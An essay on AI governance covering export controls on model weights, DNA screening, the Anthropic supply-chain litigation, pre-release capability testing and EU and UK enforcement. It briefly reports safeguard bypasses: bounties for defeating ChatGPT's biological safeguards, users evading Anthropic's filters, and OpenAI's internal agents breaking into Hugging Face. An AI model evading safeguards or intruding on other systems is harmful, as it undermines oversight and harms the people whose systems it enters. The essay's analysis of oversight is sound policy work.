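### The rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to apply export controls to AI models. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Steptoe, a law firm, calls the rule the first export control on model weights.

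The control applied to models above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it exempted models whose weights were widely available and closed models less powerful than the best of these. The exemption would therefore have grown as open models improved, and companies would not have needed a license to export abilities that any foreign buyer could already download. But this also made the control depend on how a model compared with open models instead of on how dangerous it was. If one company had published the weights of a dangerous model, other companies could have exported, without a license, closed models that were nearly as dangerous.

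Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. BIS did not enforce it while preparing a replacement.

Law firms have disagreed about what is left of the AI Diffusion Rule. Baker McKenzie concluded that the control on closed models had "effectively been removed," while Morrison Foerster observed in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that BIS had not specifically addressed the weights. GAO has since decided that a blanket refusal to enforce an export rule can itself be a rule subject to congressional review. Pillsbury advises exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, which it says "remains codified and legally in effect."

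Even if fully enforced, the rule would have left most of the problem unaddressed. It covered the transfer of model weights, so it would have made theft and foreign copying harder. But it would not have applied to someone querying a model running in an American data center, and it did not require the developer to find out what the model could do.

### Rules for dangerous research

American biologists have had to look for dangerous results in advance since 2012, when the government adopted its first policy on "dual use research of concern." The latest version, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that it replaced rules built around a limited list of pathogens with a definition based on the work's possible consequences. The definition covers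 seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily, if they could seriously harm society.

Unlike the weapons treaties, the policy also assigns people to look for those outcomes. Researchers must assess their own proposals and confirm the result in writing, and their institution must certify the application. An independent body reviews doubtful cases and can audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose researchers reported no concerns. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

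The rules are much looser for work on a computer:

| Work | Treatment under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous | No federal funding |
| Experiments that might do so | Federal funding only after independent review |
| Making an agent in a laboratory from a computer design | Same rules as other experiments |
| Designing an agent on a computer without making it | Allowed, unless it involves a country, institution or person "of concern" |
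| Dangerous experiments with private money | Outside the funding ban, though institutions that also receive federal life-science money must report them |

The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences generally does not restrict computational work, including training a model that can design dangerous agents. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy mentions AI's risks but does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. The White House science office will convene agencies to monitor the combination of AI and biology.

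There is a reasonable case for this exemption. A design harms nobody until someone makes it, many designs would not work, and researchers developing treatments need similar software. The other limit is harder to defend. The policy's main penalty is the loss of research funding, which matters little to an AI company with private investors. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would take a new statute.

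### Screening DNA orders

Someone who has designed a biological agent on a computer still has to make it, and that often means buying synthetic DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. A rule requiring these checks works the same way whether the customer got the sequence from a textbook, a colleague or an AI model.

The US government's first guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening, issued in 2010, was voluntary. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made screening a condition of federal funding, and OSTP's *Framework on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented the resulting rules as a way to manage AI's risks. In 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) says this left the future of screening uncertain.

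The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that print it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, apart from limited offline use.

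NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers the system workable but too narrow. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into a law covering every supplier. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also asked for mandatory screening, in a letter described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their companies would gain safety without paying for it, but leaders of the DNA manufacturers, which would pay, also signed.

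The screening policy puts its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). That is a sensible place for the main barrier, since there are far fewer DNA suppliers than people with access to a chatbot. But AI may weaken the barrier. Many screeners look for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones, and *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that this approach will miss AI-generated agents over time. CSIS recommends that screeners also judge what a sequence does. NTI proposes that NIST test screeners on AI-designed sequences.

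This fits Wang and colleagues' recommendation to find barriers that AI weakens and strengthen them. It needs no rule about AI, and it also protects against people who never use AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, adds that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to sell to the American market, but warns that the industry could capture its regulators.

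However, a single barrier may not be enough. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) deals separately with DNA orders, biological data, specialized biological AI tools and general-purpose models, and identifies "critical gaps" in how the United States handles general-purpose models.

### A supply-chain law and Anthropic

National-security law gives officials much broader powers, and in 2026 the US government used one of them against Anthropic over the limits it placed on its AI model, Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions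 but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can compel companies to supply the government. The first option treated Anthropic as a threat to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. The president told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

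Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes that let the government exclude suppliers over risks such as spying or sabotage. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, found only one publicly reported earlier use of them. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

In August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on the first statute. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and no longer relied on its earlier claim that Anthropic kept secret access to deployed systems. Its remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, based partly on the company's criticism in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's speech, denied the company due process and made a designation the statute did not authorize. She added that the department was free to buy its AI from another company.

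In September, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Two of the three judges upheld the exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

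The judges differed on whether AI's opacity could justify singling out Anthropic. Lin reasoned that it could not, because every AI model is a black box. At the appeal hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that unpredictable AI from a vendor the government didn't trust was reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On that reasoning, the government could exclude almost any AI developer it had fallen out with.

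Critics think the majority read the statute too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court relied on a dictionary to define key terms even though Congress had shown that it had other threats in mind. The trade association CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves government contractors less certain of where they stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

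The case shows that general law can reach an AI company quickly. The department formally notified Anthropic within a week of the deadline, without new legislation. But the designation did not involve testing Claude for dangerous abilities or make it safer for the public. Its grounds were loose enough that officials could use it in a dispute over contract terms. Some frontier-model bills would name the dangers and require evidence of them, which would give officials less room to do this.

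### Testing models before release

The Defense Production Act has also been used for a purpose much closer to AI safety. President Biden's 2023 order relied on it to require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report safety test results to the government. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The requirement rested on a general law, but it ended when President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

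Tests for dangerous capability usually have two parts. Evaluators first measure what the model can do when its safeguards are off or weak. They may give it expert-level questions and tasks, or compare novices who have the model with novices who have only ordinary sources. The difference in performance between the two groups is called "uplift." Evaluators then turn the safeguards on and try to get past them. OpenAI pays outsiders to do this, offering up to $50,000 for a general method of defeating ChatGPT's biological safeguards.

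The developer compares the test results with a threshold it set beforehand, such as whether the model gives meaningful help to someone with basic training. A model that crosses the threshold gets stronger safeguards or a restricted release. This kind of threshold is a better trigger than computing power because it measures the danger itself, but it is harder to apply because people can disagree about what counts as meaningful help.

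The tests can understate a model's capabilities, since a model that fails a task today may succeed once someone gives it better tools or trains it further. They can also overstate how much a model would help in practice, because its user still has to do the laboratory work.

AI safeguards also have to work with little evidence of a user's purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had bypassed its biological safeguards and its limits on users in certain regions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the report described them as "working scientists" and did not allege that they intended harm. A court applying the general purpose criterion can examine someone's laboratory, stocks and correspondence, but a filter has only the conversation and perhaps some account details.

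| Measure | What it adds to general law | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Company testing frameworks, such as the one OpenAI published in May 2026 | A search for dangerous abilities before release | The company, and any outside testers it invites |
| California and New York laws | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | State authorities |
| EU AI Act | Compulsory testing of models with "systemic risk" | The Commission's AI Office |
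| Proposed federal frontier laws | Outside assessment of the largest developers | Private evaluators, with varying government control |

American developers therefore choose most of their own tests and thresholds. No federal law sets a dangerous-capability threshold for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a list of grave risks, and the two lists overlap heavily. A government could start from the risks on both lists, as the chemical treaty's members did with their lists, and add new capabilities as evidence appears.

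### When a company holds a model back

A developer can also keep a model from the public. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend).

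No American statute would have required this pause, and a regulator would probably have taken much longer to order one. The pause protects against misuse that nobody has yet attempted, which neither criminal law nor liability law does well. But Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough and can lift the pause at any time. The FTC could act if the company secretly broke its commitment, but not if it announced that it was changing its policy. Its competitors are free to release equally capable models in the meantime, which would make the pause less useful and more expensive for Anthropic.

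A pause on general release also leaves the model in use inside the company, which is where OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A law could support voluntary pauses without deciding which models to hold back. It could require developers to publish the conditions for lifting a pause, show an outside tester evidence that they have met those conditions, and apply the same conditions to risky internal use.

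## Which rules last longer and who enforces them

Rules for AI developers have to keep up as models change, and they need officials who can judge whether a safeguard works. Supporters of general law argue that it does better on both counts, because rules that name no technology last longer and existing regulators can enforce them against AI companies as they do against everyone else. The EU's experience is mainly relevant to the claim about how long rules last, and Britain's to the claim about enforcement.

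### What neutrality did for the AI Act

Ojanen tested the first claim on the AI Act by reading nine policy documents, including the final Act, that mention technological neutrality or "future-proof" law. Ojanen compared how EU institutions, AI companies and campaigners used those ideas, then examined how neutrality affected the Act's definition of AI, approach to risk and enforcement.

Neutrality helped with the definition of AI. Industry and the Council wanted a narrow definition based on machine learning, which would have given companies more certainty. The Commission and Parliament wanted a broad one that could cover future systems, and they largely got it. But the Act also gained when legislators abandoned neutrality and added rules for general-purpose models. Ojanen concludes that what matters is whether a rule widens or narrows the law's reach as technology changes, and the rules for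 general-purpose models widened it.

The EU AI Act tells providers of high-risk systems to manage "reasonably foreseeable" risks, which is little help with abilities that nobody foresaw. The Commission can add new high-risk uses, but only within areas the Act already lists, such as education and employment, so an AI agent that does many kinds of tasks might not fit any of them.

Ojanen thinks the Commission's power to change details will help the Act last but somewhat weaken democratic control. One alternative is a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it.

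Ojanen's 2025 study shows how people drafted and defended the Act, but not how well it works, because the Commission could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models when the study came out. It also doesn't compare the Act with the approach of a country that relied on general law. It does give a good reason to doubt that neutral wording is enough.

### Counting the models above the threshold

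The Act's threshold for "systemic risk," 10²⁵ training operations, is already showing its age. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level by mid-2025. Sorting them by when their developers announced them, and adding a forecast from Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, gives this picture:

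| Date | Models above 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| End of 2023, when negotiators agreed on the threshold | 4 |
| End of 2024 | 21 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 103 to 306 |

These counts are rough. Developers publish few details of their training, so Epoch AI often infers the computing power from a model's test scores, and these estimates are typically off by a factor of about two. It listed another 22 models that might be over the threshold.

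Training methods are also becoming 1.8 to 5.3 times more efficient each year, according to estimates cited in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. After three years of progress, a developer could match it with about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations at the slower rate or about 1.4 × 10²³ at the faster rate, both well below the threshold.

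The threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models while missing new ones as capable as those it originally covered. Missing them may not matter much if a model as good as the original GPT-4 is no longer unusually dangerous, but we can't determine that by counting operations.

A higher compute threshold only delays the problem. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030, with low and high scenarios for 2030 of about 60 and 530. The FRONTIER Act would be less affected by this growth than the EU's rule because its main duties also depend on a company's revenue and AI spending, and few companies will spend billions even if hundreds of models pass the threshold.

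### A threshold that officials can change

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. This should make the rule easier to update than the EU's law on genetically modified crops.

The Commission has been slow to use the power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that the Commission planned to review the threshold in 2026 but set aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, four months before it could start enforcing the rules, the Commission still had not committed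 to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

The Commission's priorities look wrong. Raising the threshold would reduce its workload but would not help it identify models with dangerous abilities, while better criteria could direct its attention to them. Officials have some reason to hesitate, because companies want to know which rules apply before they spend hundreds of millions on training, and every new threshold will exempt some companies.

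### Rules that age without anyone noticing

The EU's 1985 product liability directive named no technology and lasted almost forty years, while the compute threshold looked outdated before anyone could enforce it. The directive's long life is weaker evidence for neutral rules than it seems, because lawyers disagreed for much of that time about whether it covered software. An outdated threshold is easy to notice, since anyone can count the models above it, but a general rule can stay in force for decades while people become less sure what it means, and nobody has to fix it.

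A better test of how well a rule has aged is how long people can tell how it applies, and how quickly someone corrects it when they no longer can. How long the rule survives is a poor measure.

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* rejects the search for lasting rules, arguing that AI develops abilities that can't be predicted. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) responds to the same uncertainty more usefully, recommending that governments plan to review and update their rules for emerging technologies by default and use imagined scenarios to prepare for extreme risks. That advice suits neutral and AI-specific rules equally well. The AI Act already requires the Commission to review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, but legislators don't have to act on the reviews.

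### Two amendments at different speeds

In 2026, EU legislators delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and quickly added a new part to the Act. The delayed duties will start in December 2027 at the earliest, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Raposo complains that the EU only gave itself more time.

The ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, came much faster. Around the turn of the year, users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced large numbers of sexualized images of women and children. Negotiators agreed to the ban on 7 May, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*, and it took effect on 2 December.

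The ban was easier to write because it covers a single act, whereas the high-risk duties apply to many products and depend on technical standards that did not exist. The Commission can't add a ban on its own, but a law amending the Act happened to be going through Parliament when the scandal broke. Without that law, the ban would probably have taken much longer.

Even the name of the technology can change faster than the law. In September 2026, a US executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" without changing its legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but an agency's notice about "Super Intelligence" might concern a spam filter. Laws that define AI by what it does will still cover the same systems, but people may have trouble finding the rules that apply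 to them.

### Waiting for standards

The delay to the high-risk duties shows how much detail a neutral rule leaves to others. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure, because software that reads X-rays needs different tests from software that marks essays. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the details. If a company follows a harmonized standard (one the EU has officially recognized), regulators presume it meets the matching requirement.

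According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for harmonized standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Commission hasn't yet asked for standards on general-purpose models. It points developers to the voluntary code of practice, but following the code doesn't give them a presumption of compliance.

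Besides delay, Ojanen worries about industry's influence over standards. Companies largely drive the standards bodies and can often assess their own compliance. How much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool is a political question, but a technical committee may answer it in a document that few people outside the industry read. A company that wants weak rules may have more success with such a committee than with a regulator.

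General law has the same problem, with no committees to work on it. The "reasonable care" standard doesn't include a method for testing a language model either. Judges or existing regulators have to work one out, so the argument again depends on whether they can.

### Britain's existing regulators

The British government has relied on existing regulators since March 2023, when it published five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, for them to apply in their own fields. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government had written to 19 regulators as part of its effort to build up their abilities. It also planned a bill to let regulators in any sector set up sandboxes.

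The advantage of relying on existing regulators is that a medical regulator already understands hospitals and a financial regulator already understands banks. But parliamentary reviews have repeatedly questioned whether regulators are equipped to oversee AI. *Governance of AI*, a 2024 report by a House of Commons committee, found that the approach would depend on regulators' powers, coordination and resources. It urged the next government to be ready to write AI-specific laws if existing powers and companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

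Finance should be one of the easier cases, since its regulators have large staffs and long experience with complicated software. Yet in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized them for reacting to events and leaving firms to work out how existing rules apply to AI, according to HFW's *AI in financial services*. The Treasury answered that existing rules require firms to manage the risks of AI (Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026)). Both can be right, because a bank may know that it must control the risks of an AI system that approves loans, but not which tests would satisfy the regulator. The regulator could fix that by publishing guidance, without a new law.

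The committee also wanted the Treasury to name the main AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. Financial regulators could then supervise those suppliers directly, instead of trying to influence them through the banks that use them. In April, the Treasury was still gathering evidence. The power to name critical third parties is a general one that can be applied to AI companies, so the obstacle was the government's pace rather than a gap in the law.

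The problem is worse where a harm crosses several fields. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it. At a hearing in February 2026, witnesses from the bodies responsible for equality, data protection and communications called for more money and closer cooperation. Regulators nearly always want more money, but the call for cooperation suggests that they see problems none of them can handle alone.

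### Parliament's call for an AI bill

That hearing was part of an inquiry by the Joint Committee on Human Rights into whether existing law protects human rights from AI. The committee's members, drawn from both Houses and several parties, took evidence at ten sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee's September report, called the law "patchy and confused." It found that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems.

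Suppose a British retailer buys AI software to screen job applicants, and the software unfairly rejects older people. The equality regulator can investigate the discrimination, and the data protection regulator can examine the use of personal data. Both will probably start with the retailer, although only the developer, which trained the model, can change it. The contract may also make the retailer responsible for any claims. Regulating AI only where people use it can therefore put pressure on the company least able to correct the fault.

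The committee made 20 recommendations, including an AI bill, a new regulator, duties on developers to look for harm and a ban on inferring people's emotions (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). Its chair, Alex Sobel, wants a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). He also said that no country has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose, so the committee wasn't simply asking Britain to copy the EU.

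The inquiry is good evidence that responsibility is scattered. It doesn't show how often people go without a remedy, or that a new regulator would cost less or work better than giving existing regulators the same powers and staff. The committee could reasonably reply that governments have had since 2023 to give them those powers and staff.

The government had two months to respond and had not done so by 17 November. At the end of that month, the magazine Business Quarter reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a British bill. An international agreement could help with frontier models, which companies sell everywhere, but it would do little for the rejected job applicant.

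### The EU AI Office

The EU chose a specialist body, the European Commission's AI Office, to oversee the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents and test models. The Commission can also fine developers and restrict the sale of their models (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Within about two months, the Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled testers but no legal power to inspect models, so it depends on developers' cooperation.

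The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That would have been about one person for each model above the threshold in mid-2025. If the threshold and the staff stayed the same, Kumar and Manning's forecast would leave each person with roughly three to nine models by the end of 2028. Some of those models would be out of use by then, but each new model can also come in several versions. An outdated threshold therefore weakens enforcement too, because it spreads the testers over models that don't need testing.

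Regulators that specialize in AI don't always act faster than general ones. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT four months after its release, while the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. However, the Italian authority could only deal with privacy, so it had no reason to ask whether the model could help someone attack a computer network.

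### Expertise and capture

A single AI regulator would repeatedly see the same developers and the same kinds of failure. It could compare two companies' safety tests and notice when one left something out. Thirteen regulators would each have to hire people who understand language models, in competition with AI companies that pay far more.

The drawback of an agency that deals with only one industry is the risk of capture, which Teachout sees as the main reason to avoid one. Its staff will talk mostly to AI companies and may hope to work for them later. Companies also have more to gain from influencing a regulator that makes all the decisions. OpenAI supports stronger rules in Britain, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. It may simply want clear rules, but a company's support for a new regulator is a reason to look closely at that regulator's powers.

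Spreading the work among many regulators makes it harder for one industry to influence them all. But ministers can also put pressure on regulators that cover the whole economy, such as Britain's competition authority. In January 2025, the British government replaced the authority's chair, whom it considered insufficiently focused on growth, with a former head of Amazon's British business.

A lack of expertise can also lead to capture. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because it didn't have the staff to do it all itself. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A regulator that can't check a company's claims has to trust them, whether it oversees one industry or many. This is a serious danger for AI because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does.

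Governments can separate technical expertise from the power to punish. A central body could test models, collect incident reports and lend engineers to other regulators, while those regulators and the courts kept their powers to act. In the hiring case, the central body could test the software and tell the equality regulator that complaints at other employers involved the same model. If the central body began to favor developers, the equality regulator could still investigate and the applicant could still sue.

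This arrangement would work only if the central body had a legal right to inspect models and the other regulators had to respond to its findings. It should also publish its test results, with limits on dangerous details, so outsiders could notice if it was too lenient with a company. Britain could try this without building a new regulator from scratch because its AI Security Institute already has much of the technical staff. Parliament would have to give the Institute those powers.
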